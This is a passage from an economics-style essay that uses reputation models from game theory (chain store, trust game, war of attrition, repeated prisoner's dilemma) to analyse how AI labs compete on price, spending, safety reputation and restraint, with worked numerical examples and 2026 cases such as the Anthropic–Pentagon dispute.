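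OpenAI and Anthropic also cut prices against each other. Within hours of each other on 22 September, OpenAI released a new Sol at half the discounted price of the old one, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 at 20% less than its predecessor. Woolf sees a clear tit-for-tat, but thinks only outside pressure, mainly from cheap substitutes, explains a cut as large as 80%.

If a lab cut its price because its costs had fallen, it lost nothing and did not fight in the model's sense. Both labs attributed the September cuts to lower running costs. But in *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan 2026), Ara Kharazian, the lead economist at Ramp, said the price war was reducing the labs' ability to profit from AI. Outsiders cannot see what a token costs either lab, so they cannot tell how much of each cut was a sacrifice. Even a real sacrifice may have been meant to win customers from DeepSeek that month rather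 than to deter later challengers.

A low price can also deter entry even when the challenger knows the incumbent's type. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), a first developer sets a low fee in advance and cannot raise it after a second developer decides to stay out. A three-month discount lacks this commitment, since a challenger whose model is a year away can expect the discount to have ended by then. The first developer can instead keep the second out by making its model less open, and still charge the higher monopoly fee. If entry costs are low enough, even a completely closed model does not deter entry at that fee.

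Challengers kept coming in 2026. In June, Google cut the monthly price of its cheapest AI plan by $3, to $4.99, and Meta launched its first paid tiers, starting at $7.99, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers* (2026). In July, the Japanese trade site クラウド Watch (2026), in *値下げ合戦の裏で「実は割高」に？*, described Meta and SpaceXAI competing with OpenAI on token prices. By August, *AI companies are now racing to the bottom* (Martindale, 2026) attributed falling prices to competing models. DeepSeek updated its small model again in October.

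These cases show that the price cuts did not keep out well-funded rivals. They don't show how many start-ups gave up before training a model, because companies rarely announce plans they have dropped. But in Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium, a strong reputation for toughness prevents fights because challengers stay out without testing it, so repeated price wars suggest that no lab had such a reputation. Customers can also switch easily. Woolf points out that programmers can try a rival's model by changing a setting, so a lab that drives out one challenger may soon lose the same customers to another.

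### Spending and hiring

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. If any of them meant its spending to frighten the others into building less, it failed. All four had higher spending plans for 2026 in October than in January, and the combined total rose from at least $640 billion to between $720 billion and $740 billion. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion in October, but it did so because suppliers were late.

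Signed commitments are larger still. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported $811 billion of purchase commitments and other contractual obligations at the end of June (Chang 2026, *Alphabet's purchase commitments surge past US$800 billion amid AI infrastructure expansion*). Three months later its filing showed $1.08 trillion, with some payments due after 2031 (Rijo 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Meta's commitments exceed $800 billion, and the Chinese financial site 金融界 (2026, *美股科技巨头加码“烧钱”！AI支出承诺超3万亿美元*) reports that slightly less than half of this is for data-centre leases that have not yet begun and run for up to 30 years. With Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, the total passes $3 trillion (Stanciuc 2026, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*). Sean found that the big buyers count commitments differently, so these sums are only roughly comparable.

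None of this spending requires a reputational motive. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, describes strong demand for AI, which would lead each company to build even if it had no rivals to impress. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to artificial general intelligence in which firms invest even when they expect to lose money, because the winner takes most of the prize. In such a race, an opportunist would invest just as a leader who hates coming second would.

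Spending on this scale does hurt the spender. Meta's third-quarter revenue rose 26% to $64.6 billion, but its capital spending nearly doubled. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that this spending and legal settlements squeezed profit. Meta's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, turned negative, and its shares fell the next day (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*). But a costly signal is informative only if an opportunist would not copy it, and strong demand gives opportunists a reason to build too.

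The best-known hiring raid also fits the chain-store model poorly. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta was trying to catch up, so it was more a challenger than an incumbent, and every researcher it hired brought skills that its rival lost. Investors still funded new labs. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion in July 2025.

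### Toughness can speed rivals up

A reputation for toughness may lead rivals to spend more and move faster. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, and gives this as one reason to doubt that racing serves a developer's own interests. All four companies have raised their spending plans, which is consistent with this argument, although strong demand would have produced the same pattern.

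A rival already in the race has different options from a challenger outside it. In Kreps and Wilson's game, a challenger that stays out earns zero whatever the incumbent does. A lab that stops developing while its rival continues loses ground every month and still faces the risk that the rival causes a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with two equally advanced firms and payoffs in multiples of current profit. If both stop at once, each gets 10. If one firm never stops, the other gets about 0.74 by stopping and about 1.18 by continuing to race. A firm that is sure its rival is relentless therefore races, although both would do far better if both stopped. In this example, a developer known for never stopping gains nothing from its reputation. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* found that people playing a simplified AI race also responded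 to early aggression.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger comes from developing more powerful technology, and low prices do not add to it. A lab can compete relentlessly on price while holding back its most advanced research. OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper models in September 2026, shortly after the heads of both companies had called for slower development at the frontier. Nolan notes that neither release was a major step up in capabilities.

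### Small and large subsidies to challengers

A government that wants a national AI developer may pay part of that developer's costs. *Equilibrium behaviors in repeated games* (Li and Pei, 2021) shows that a small subsidy to challengers can make an incumbent fight more, while a large one removes the incumbent's reason to fight.

Their incumbent is patient and faces an endless series of challengers, each of whom plays once and thinks the incumbent may be a committed fighter. The incumbent decides whether to set low prices at the same time as each challenger decides whether to enter, so low prices cost it money even when nobody enters. This timing fits AI better than Kreps and Wilson's, because labs set prices without knowing who is planning a training run.

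The game has many equilibria, so Li and Pei calculate the lowest share of rounds in which an opportunist fights in any of them. That share is (1 − c)b / (1 − cb), where c is the cost of low prices as a fraction of what the incumbent earns when a challenger stays out. In the invented example, b and c are both 1/2.

An incumbent that always fought would keep challengers out and earn 1 − c, or 1/2, per round, so every equilibrium must give it about that much. Challengers stay out only if they expect a fight with probability of at least 1/2. If the incumbent fights half the time while they stay out, it earns 3/4 per round. It needs to do this in only two-thirds of rounds to average 1/2 and can concede to entrants in the other third, so it fights in one round out of three.

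A subsidy makes entry more attractive, so it takes a higher perceived chance of a fight to keep challengers out. The table applies Li and Pei's formula to the invented example.

| Subsidy to each challenger | Chance of a fight needed to keep it out | Lowest share of rounds with a fight | Share of rounds with entry in that equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| $0.5 billion | 75% | 60% | 20% |
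| $0.8 billion | 90% | 82% | 9% |
| More than $1 billion | No chance is high enough | 0% | 100% |

A subsidy above $1 billion covers the challenger's whole loss from a price war. The challenger then enters whether or not it expects a fight, so an opportunist has no reason to fight.

The third column is a minimum. Even without a subsidy, there is an equilibrium in which the incumbent always fights, so a small subsidy rules out the less aggressive equilibria without necessarily increasing fighting in the others. In the least aggressive equilibrium, the subsidy also makes entry rarer. A government that spends $0.5 billion per challenger may get cheaper AI for its businesses and still have no national developer. To be sure of getting one, it has to cover the challenger's losses in a price war.

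Real state support differs from the model because a national developer returns with each new generation of AI models, and its government can renew the funding. If a government intends to keep funding its developer whatever the losses, a foreign lab's price cuts can take customers from that developer but cannot deter it.

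## When does an AI developer gain from a name for safety?

A customer has to decide how much to rely on an AI model before knowing how carefully the developer tested it. A developer with a reputation for safety can win more of that customer's work, but to earn that reputation it has to pay for careful testing while customers still doubt the developer.

### The trust game

In a trust game, one player decides whether to rely on another, who can repay the trust or exploit it. Suppose a developer earns $3 million a round if customers rely on its model for important work, such as settling insurance claims, and $1 million if they use it only for minor tasks. Careful testing costs the developer $1 million. A customer gains 1 by relying on a well-tested model, loses 1 by relying on a badly tested one, and gets 0 from minor use. Everyone learns at the end of the round whether the developer tested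 carefully. The developer's payoff, in millions of dollars, comes first in each cell.

| | Customer relies on the model | Customer uses it for minor tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Developer takes care | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Developer cuts corners | 3, −1 | 1, 0 |

The developer has the same payoffs as the firm in Mailath and Samuelson's example, so a single round has the same outcome. Customers use the model only for minor tasks, and the developer cuts corners and earns $1 million instead of $2 million. Customers rely on the model only if they think the developer is at least 50% likely to take care, so q, the confidence that observers need, is 0.5.

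A long-run player's Stackelberg action is the one it would most like to commit to. Here that action is taking care, and the developer's ideal payoff is $2 million a round.

### At most six rounds of disbelief

Levine and Fudenberg (1989) proved the theorem behind the chain store's guaranteed payoff in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*. The theorem applies to care as well as to fighting. If customers think the developer might be a type that always takes care, a patient enough developer earns close to $2 million a round in every equilibrium.

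The proof considers a developer that takes care in every round, whatever its real type. Suppose customers initially think there is a 1% chance that it is the committed type (p0 = 0.01). If they refuse to rely on the model in some round, they must have thought the probability of care was below 50%. When they then see that the developer took care, Bayes' rule divides its reputation by that probability, so its reputation more than doubles.

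The reputation is at least 2% after one such round and at least 64% after six. A seventh doubling would take it past 100%, which is impossible, so customers can refuse in at most six rounds, however long the game lasts. The general limit is K = log(p0)/log(q), the number of times one can divide p0 by q before passing 1. In this example K is 6.6, which rounds down to six.

The six rounds may never happen. If customers expect even an opportunist to take care, they rely on the model from the start, and the developer's reputation stays at 1%.

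In the worst case for the developer, all six rounds come at the beginning. It earns nothing in them, because it pays for testing and sells only minor use, and it earns $2 million in every later round. Its average payoff, discounted by d, is then d⁶ times the ideal.

| Discount factor (d) | Guaranteed share of the ideal payoff | Guaranteed average per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% | $0.03 million |
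| 0.9 | 53% | $1.06 million |
| 0.99 | 94% | $1.88 million |

A developer that always cuts corners earns at least $1 million a round, which is half the ideal. The guarantee is therefore higher than that minimum only if d is above about 0.89, and at 0.9 it is only slightly higher.

These figures are the least the developer gets in any equilibrium, because it could always imitate the committed type. Wolitzky points out that the theorem does not imply that the developer will take care in every round, since it may do better by sometimes cutting corners.

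The limit depends much less on customers' initial doubt than on how confident they need to be. If p0 is one in a thousand instead of one in a hundred, the limit rises only from six rounds to nine. Customers with more to lose from careless AI are slower to reward a careful developer. A hospital that would lose nine times as much from a careless model as it would gain from a careful one needs to be 90% sure, which raises the limit to 43 rounds when p0 is one in a hundred. The guaranteed share then falls to 65% at a d of 0.99 and to 1% at a d of 0.9.

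### Why customers must be short-sighted

The theorem applies to observers who care only about the present round, such as a customer who wants to know whether the developer will be careful this time. A long record of care answers that question.

A bank considering moving all its systems onto the model is like the boss in Wolitzky's example, who wonders whether good work will stop after a promotion. The bank may suspect that the developer plans to take care until the move is complete and cut corners afterwards. Every careful release so far is as consistent with that plan as with real commitment, so the developer's record cannot remove the suspicion. The theorem therefore fails when the observer is also a long-run player, even if the player building the reputation is much more patient.

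A developer with many customers can partly reassure new ones through its record. A bank considering its model, for example, can look at how the developer treated banks that adopted it earlier. A government that is the first to depend on a model for its defence has no earlier case to look at.

A different problem arises when customers see only recent rounds, as in a 2014 trust game by Liu and Skrzypacz that Wolitzky describes. Customers' trust grows with the time since the last lapse, and an opportunist exploits that trust as soon as its visible record is clean. Trust then builds up again, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. If customers behave like this, they should be most careful after a long run without accidents.

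### What a gain requires

A developer gains from a name for safety only if outsiders can see its care. In the insurance example, the developer tests its model whether or not customers rely on it, so customers learn something even in rounds when they don't. Levine and Fudenberg warn that their result changes if the players move in turn, because different plans can then look the same from outside. Some kinds of care, such as protecting customers' records, begin only after customers hand the records over. If customers expect the worst, they hand over nothing, and a careful developer never gets to show its care.

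To gain from a name for safety, a developer also needs someone willing to pay for its safety work. An insurer will pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes with claims, because those mistakes cost the insurer money. It has much less reason to pay for safeguards that stop a stranger from using the model to attack a power station. Much of what AI developers call safety is of this second kind and mostly benefits people who are not customers.

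Finally, the care must be too expensive for an opportunist to copy. Suppose a name for safety would bring a lab $200 million in extra sales. An opportunist would accept a delay costing $100 million to get it, so observers would learn nothing from such a delay. They would learn something from a delay costing $300 million, because only a lab that cared about the risk itself would accept it. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, describes a dilemma in which companies can send cheap signals without changing what they do, but may be unable to compete if they send expensive ones.

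This condition matters more to some observers than to others. In the theorem, the insurer doesn't mind imitation, because it gets a well-tested model whether or not the developer is sincere. Imitation is a problem for a regulator who wants to know what a lab will do when the stakes are far higher, because an opportunist may stop imitating then.

Holding back a model can also make a developer look technically weak. Wolitzky presents a 2020 model by Harry Pei in which diners want a restaurant whose cook is both talented and hard-working. If hard work comes more easily to talented cooks, then hard work is also evidence of talent. Restraint in releasing AI models probably comes more easily to labs with poor models, because they lose less by delaying. A lab that wants credit for restraint therefore has to show that it had a model worth releasing.

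These results depend on committed types, which published trust games about AI do not yet include. In *Trust or Check?* (2026), developers either pay for safe systems or save the money, and users choose among five strategies that differ in when they adopt a system and how often they check it. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) adds regulators and models reputation as a public record of whether a regulator is good or bad. Users can refuse to trust AI when the record is bad, and the paper argues that users who do this are vital. Both papers study how strategies spread through a population, so the six-round limit is a result from economics that nobody has tested on AI developers.

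### Four ways to pay for a signal

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a report in October 2023 on how companies and governments can make their intentions about AI credible. It defines costly signals as statements or actions that would bring the sender a loss if it backed down. This is wider than the economists' definition because it includes promises that require no sacrifice when made. CSET distinguishes four kinds by when the sender bears the loss. The last column below is an inference from the models.

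| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | CSET's examples | Why an opportunist might still send it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Only if it breaks a public commitment | Policy statements, promises to test models | It expects the promise to stay cheap to keep |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens later | Test facilities, licensing and registration | The facilities also improve its products |
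| Instalment costs | Over time, after the commitment | Continuing verification, accounting for chips in data centres | It can stop paying once the name is no longer useful |
| Reducible costs | At the start, with some of it recoverable | More interpretable models | It expects to recover most of the money |

CSET gives Anthropic's delayed release of Claude as an example of instalment costs. According to *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. Anthropic began to deploy Claude after the gap between it and publicly available models had narrowed. In CSET's view, Anthropic made its commitment to safety more credible by giving up revenue that it could not win back, and its aim was to encourage better norms in the industry rather than to gain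 market share.

The delay was less informative in 2022 than it looks now. Nobody yet knew how many people would want a chatbot, so Anthropic may have thought it was giving up little. An opportunist that was not ready to serve millions of users might have waited too. Most outsiders also learned of the decision only after deployment had begun, because Anthropic's account of it appeared in March 2023.

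Observers have also disagreed about what type of developer the delay revealed. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, repeats a charge that Anthropic's leaders led early investors and staff to believe that the company would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and other systems that it described as advancing the frontier. This was the single breach that ends a reputation for anyone who had thought the company was committed to never going first, but no breach for anyone who had thought it was committed to holding back models that it judged too dangerous. Anthropic's 2023 account covers a decision about one model and does not settle which reading was right.

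### Holding back Claude Mythos

The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview gave outsiders much more information. Anthropic had concluded that the model was too good at cyberattacks for a broad release, but on 7 April 2026 it published a system card, a document describing the model's abilities and risks. *The Deferral Trap*, from CPPPE, a University of Maryland centre, reports that the card ran to 244 pages. Anthropic gave selected technology partners access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their defences before other developers had similar models.

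The card largely kept Anthropic from looking weak, because it showed readers what the company was holding back. It also worked as an advertisement. Publicity and closer ties with the partners may later have made up for some of the lost sales, which would make those sales a reducible cost rather than an instalment cost.

The wider release came nine weeks after the announcement, which is a fairly short wait. According to the critic Ed Zitron's newsletter, Where's Your Ed At, 150 organisations in 15 countries received the model on 2 June, and Anthropic released a version with added safeguards, called Fable, on 9 June.

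After June, restricted releases became harder to interpret. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the Trump administration, it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. The geopolitical risk firm Stratfor reports that on the same day Anthropic said the Commerce Department had cleared it to release Mythos 5 to a small set of approved organisations. Both committed and opportunistic labs have to accept limits a government imposes, so observers learn nothing about a lab's type when it complies.

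### Customers and recruits

There is little evidence that customers pay for safety, and most of it concerns reliability. PitchBook (2026), which sells data on private companies, explains Anthropic's lead with business customers by the cost of finished work. It estimates that a typical office task costs about $2.56 to complete with Claude Opus 4.8 and about $5.83 with the lowest-priced model. It adds that staff time spent on failures makes cheap models even more expensive to use. These savings go directly to the customer, and PitchBook's comparison gives no reason to think that the same customers would pay Anthropic to hold back a model that could harm somebody else.

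Some customers would rather developers did not hold back. In September 2026, after Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to slow the pace of AI development, Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the promises had unsettled some start-ups that buy from them. A start-up whose product improves whenever the underlying model does has good reason to worry about slower releases, so a stronger reputation for restraint would make a lab less attractive to it.

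Recruitment is a clearer example of how a developer gains from a name for safety. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's team for controlling AI systems more intelligent than people, resigned and joined Anthropic. Fortune (2024) reports he had decided that OpenAI's management would not give his team the resources it had promised. OpenAI then disbanded the team. Leike is only one recruit, however, and he had seen OpenAI's conduct from the inside, whereas most applicants have to judge a company by what it shows them.

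Employees who want restraint can also fail to get it and stay anyway. The Information reports that Google signed a classified AI deal with the Pentagon despite staff opposition. A company suffers for disappointing its employees only if enough of them leave or enough good applicants go elsewhere.

### The dispute with the Defense Department

The most expensive known test of a lab's restraint came from a customer, the US Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security work, but its contracts still prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.

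Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until 27 February to accept the new terms. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk, and on 6 March an official ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

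The refusal was a stronger signal to observers than the 2022 delay because Anthropic knew who the customer was, had a deadline, and could expect to lose the work. An opportunist that cared mainly about government contracts would have signed. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the punishment, according to Huamani (2026), in *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for ‘arrogance,’ and that’s illegal*, so another supplier was ready to take the work Anthropic had given up. OpenAI isn't necessarily an opportunist, since a lab may care about safety and still think military use acceptable.

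Anthropic sued, and the courts have disagreed with one another. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the government had acted illegally. She found that it wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising the government's views, and had no real basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model. On her reading, the government behaved like the chain store that fights one entrant to warn the others.

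The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers, and Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* reports that the department still planned to finish removing Anthropic's products by 30 September.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case under a different law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing work the department considered authorised (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

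Katsas's reasoning explains why the same reputation can attract one audience and repel another. A recruit or a worried citizen values a lab that keeps to its limits whatever it loses by doing so. A military buyer who believes the lab will do this has to plan for the limits blocking something it wants to do. The more convincing Anthropic's commitment became, the more reason the department had to avoid depending on the company. Further consistency would not have won the department over, because it objected to the limits themselves and did not doubt that Anthropic was sincere about them.

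### Do careful developers raise their rivals' standards?

Some supporters of a safety-minded lab hope that its conduct will change how its rivals behave. Rosenstock describes how well-intentioned companies could use their technological lead to establish a norm. For example, once customers and regulators expect a safety report with each release, they will wonder why a lab doesn't publish one. A rival may then improve its conduct for purely commercial reasons.

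Rivals notice these comparisons. Helen Toner was on OpenAI's board when CSET published the report, which she helped write. Sam Altman told her that its praise for Anthropic's delay had harmed OpenAI. His objection to the comparison suggests that he thought a name for safety was worth something.

Events in spring 2026 offer some support for the hope. CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026) summarises a *TIME* article of 24 April, which found that leading companies were increasingly restricting access to their most capable models, including GPT-Rosalind and Claude Mythos. The article appeared less than three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, so rivals may have followed its lead. They may equally have reached dangerous capabilities at about the same time and made the same judgement independently.

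A lab that holds back changes its rivals' incentives only if someone they care about penalises them for not doing the same. OpenAI instead gained users when it released ChatGPT while Anthropic was keeping Claude back, and a contract when it signed with the Pentagon after Anthropic refused to.

Critics make the harsher charge that safety talk is marketing. Zitron's *The Hater's Guide to Anthropic*, published in Where's Your Ed At, accuses the company of spending most of five years presenting itself as the safe and trustworthy choice. In June he described Amodei's AI warnings as scaremongering that served to sell models. The charge has some logic, since warning that a model is too powerful to release also implies that it is very good.

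In the trust game, an opportunist that wants a name for safety has to do the testing, so customers get a well-tested model even if its motive is commercial. That motive is a more serious objection where a developer can talk about safety instead of practising it. Rosenstock argues that ethical statements alone cannot signal ethical intent, because they would have to go together reliably with ethical behaviour.

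The Pentagon dispute is the best evidence that Anthropic's restraint is more than talk, because the company kept its limits and lost a large customer. The evidence is not conclusive, since the dispute was very public and an opportunist might have accepted the loss if it expected to gain more from recruits and other customers who admired the refusal. Giving up something valuable would be better evidence of sincerity if the lab expected few people to hear about it, but then few people could learn from it.

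## What happens when two rivals build reputations against each other?

Like customers and one-time challengers, a rival lab judges a lab's reputation, but it also has its own to protect and expects to compete again next year. Each lab therefore has to work out what the other is like while managing what the other believes about it.

### Two sides that refuse to give in

In Kreps and Wilson's second model, the incumbent faces the same challenger in every round. The challenger may now be a committed type too, so each side is unsure of the other's type. A committed challenger has a b above 1, so it profits from entering even when the incumbent fights, and it always enters. An opportunistic challenger loses 1 − b each time the incumbent fights.

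Either side can lose its reputation in a single move. A challenger that stays out once has shown that it is an opportunist, and the incumbent deters it from then on. A concession ends the incumbent's reputation, as in the one-sided game. Two opportunists may therefore fight what economists call a war of attrition, in which each keeps fighting at a loss, hoping that the other will give in first.

An opportunist can't plan to give in on a particular date, because a rival that foresaw the date would hold out until then. Instead it gives in with a small probability in each round, just high enough to make one more round of fighting worthwhile for the rival. With t rounds left, a rival that does not know its opponent's type estimates the chance of giving in as 1/(at) for the challenger and (1 − b)/(bt) for the incumbent. Kreps and Wilson derive these rates for very short rounds.

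In an invented example, an established lab and a rival contest a market for 100 weeks, with a = 2 and b = 1/2. In each week of fighting, the established lab loses 1 and the rival loses 1/2. If the rival gives in, the established lab earns 2 in every remaining week. If the established lab gives in, the rival earns 1/2 in every remaining week. At the start, each thinks there is a 10% chance that the other is committed. The table shows what happens if neither gives in.

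| Weeks left | Belief that the established lab is committed | Belief that the rival is committed | Chance that the established lab gives in that week | Chance that the rival gives in that week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 32% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 20% | 45% | 2% | 1% |
| 25 | 40% | 63% | 4% | 2% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | None | None |

With 50 weeks left, for example, the established lab pays 1 for a 1% chance of winning 100.

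The rival's reputation starts at 32% because an opportunistic rival usually gives up before the war begins. The established lab has more to win, so a small weekly chance of victory is enough to keep it fighting. In equilibrium the rival therefore has only a small chance of giving in each week, and its reputation grows slowly. Both reputations have to reach 100% at the same moment, since an opportunist that was sure its opponent was committed would quit at once. The rival's reputation can only reach 100% in time if it starts higher. The rival therefore quits immediately with a probability of 68%, and if it doesn't, the established lab's estimate of the chance that the rival is committed jumps from 10% to 32%.

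Once the war starts, an opportunist on either side gains nothing from it on average, because its losses cancel out its possible winnings. The war has about a one-in-three chance of still going after 50 weeks. It goes on forever only if both labs are committed, which has a 1% chance here.

Two rivals will fight a long war only if both expect to benefit from their reputations later. Kreps and Wilson also considered a series of challengers that each play once. If the challengers all share the same type, an opportunist who goes first nearly always stays out, because it won't be there to benefit from a reputation for persistence. A long war is therefore more likely between two established labs than between a lab and a start-up with money for one training run.

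### Two labs that don't want to slow down

In this model, if two labs each want to be known as unwilling to slow down, one will probably back off early. If neither does, every further month of racing makes both look more committed, even though both may be opportunists. Outsiders who see a long race should therefore be cautious about concluding that the leaders of both labs would never stop.

The war-of-attrition prediction depends on what happens to a lab that gives in. In Kreps and Wilson's model, that lab earns zero and is safe, so an opportunist that is sure its rival is committed will quit. In a race that may end in disaster, as in Fudenberg and Koh's example, an opportunist with the same belief keeps racing. The war of attrition therefore fits a contest over prices or customers better than a contest to build the most powerful system.

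It also fits a disagreement between labs that want to cooperate on different terms. Suppose two labs would both rather share one safety-testing standard than use two, but each prefers its own. The lab whose standard wins earns 2 a round, the other earns 1, and both earn 0 while they disagree. In *Reputation with Long Run Players*, Atakan and Ekmekci (2008) studied games of this kind in which the players move in turn and each may be committed to its own preferred outcome. They proved that play approaches a war of attrition as the rounds get shorter. If the two labs start with equal reputations, an opportunist earns 1 a round on average, the same as if it had accepted the other lab's standard at the start.

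### A reputation for matching restraint

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose two labs choose in each round whether to hold back or race. Each earns 1 if both hold back and 0 if both race. If only one races, it earns 1.5 and the other loses 0.5. If both know the number of rounds, backward induction implies that they race in every round, just as Selten's chain store concedes in every town.

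Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that a small doubt about how the other player will behave can sustain cooperation until near the end of the game. In their main model, one player suspects that the other may play tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's last move. Suppose lab A thinks there is a 10% chance that lab B plays tit-for-tat, but lab B is in fact an opportunist.

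If B races after A has held back, A learns that B is an opportunist, and both labs race from then on and earn nothing. The betrayal is therefore worth at most 1.5 to B. If B keeps matching, A has a reason to keep holding back. With n rounds left, A can earn at least 0.1 × n − 0.5 by holding back until B first races. As long as B matches, its total can't fall more than 2 below A's, so with enough rounds left B also gains more by matching than by betraying.

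Kreps and colleagues prove that B matches for certain while more than (2g + 4l + 2p)/p rounds remain. Here g is the payoff from racing against a restrained rival, l is the restrained rival's loss, and p is the probability that B is a matcher. The formula gives 52 in the example, so B matches for at least the first 948 rounds of a 1,000-round game. Both labs hold back during those rounds in every equilibrium that they could not both improve on. The number of rounds with racing has a fixed limit, however long the game is. Kreps and colleagues note that this limit is too high and that the actual number may be much smaller.

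Both sides can show restraint even if A knows that B is an opportunist, as long as B is not sure that A knows. B then matches A's moves in the hope of deceiving A, and A pretends to be deceived because it gains from B's restraint.

The choice of committed type matters here, as it did for the chain store. If B might be a type that always holds back, rather than a matcher, A could race in every round without penalty. Restraint is worthwhile in the model because a matcher races when its rival does.

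Kreps and colleagues also examined players who are uncertain about each other's preferences rather than each other's strategies. Each player thinks there is a small chance that the other prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperative partner. Cooperation is then possible until the last few rounds, but only if both players are uncertain in this way, and there is still an equilibrium without lasting cooperation. Even two players who are certain that both prefer mutual cooperation will cooperate only if each expects the other to. Hassabis's remark that he would support a pause if every competitor paused expresses this kind of preference, which does not stop a race by itself.

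Andreoni and Miller (1993), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the 1982 theory in the laboratory. They varied whether participants could build reputations and how likely participants thought it was that their opponent was altruistic or irrational. They report strong support for the theory's predictions.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that have the same information and choose between a baseline and an accelerated AI programme. Cooperation is more stable when they think the costs of acceleration exceed the advantage of being first. Neither country can build a reputation in this model, because neither has anything to learn about the other.

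### Why two willing rivals can still fail

Cooperation ought to be easier when cheating gains nothing. Suppose two labs can take part in a shared system for reporting dangerous incidents. In each round, each lab earns 1 if both take part and 0 otherwise. There is a small chance that lab A is committed to taking part in every round. One would expect A to persuade B to take part by repeatedly doing so itself.

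Thomas and Cripps (1997) proved in *Reputation and Perfection in Repeated Common Interest Games* that this can fail when the two players are equally patient. If both care enough about the future and a committed type is unlikely enough, the game has an equilibrium in which A earns close to 0, the lowest payoff B could hold it to here. Wolitzky presents the same failure for a game in which both players may be committed.

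Atakan and Ekmekci explain how such an equilibrium works. B stays out for a long opening period. If A is an opportunist, it usually takes part but occasionally skips a round, and loses nothing by doing so because B is absent anyway. If B ever turned up in a round that A skipped, the two would move to an equilibrium in which neither takes part again. B stays away because turning up would gain it 1 but risk all its later gains.

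In a worked example with a 1% chance that A is committed and a discount factor of 0.99, this opening period can last about 170 rounds. At first B is willing to stay out if there is a 5% chance that A will skip, but near the end a 1% chance is enough, because cooperation is close and B has more to lose. Since A was 95% to 99% likely to take part anyway, each appearance adds very little to its reputation. The delay cuts each lab's average discounted payoff to about 0.18 a round, compared with 1 if they had cooperated from the start.

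Customers in the trust game refused only while they doubted the developer's care, which limited their refusals to six rounds. A rival with a long future can refuse even when it is almost sure of cooperation. Wolitzky points out that greater patience does not solve this problem, because it makes A willing to spend longer proving itself but also makes B demand more proof.

The labs may cooperate from the first round instead of reaching the bad equilibrium, but A's record cannot guarantee cooperation. *Reputation in perturbed repeated games* shows that a player who might be committed is still assured some minimum payoff against a long-run opponent, though this is generally lower than the minimum against a series of short-run opponents.

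### What makes a reputation work between equals

Atakan and Ekmekci show that the result holds again if the labs move in turn. Suppose B decides first and A sees that B has taken part. If A skipped the round, it would lose 1 immediately and reveal that it is an opportunist, so it takes part too. B can therefore go first safely. For real labs, this suggests making commitments publicly and in turn, so that neither has to guess what the other is doing.

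Observation errors can also restore the result. If observers sometimes mistake one action for another, B will occasionally appear, by accident, to have taken part, and can see how A responds. B then learns A's whole strategy, including how A reacts to events that should never happen in equilibrium. Wolitzky lists two other conditions that restore the result in this game: limited memory, and one player being much more patient than the other.

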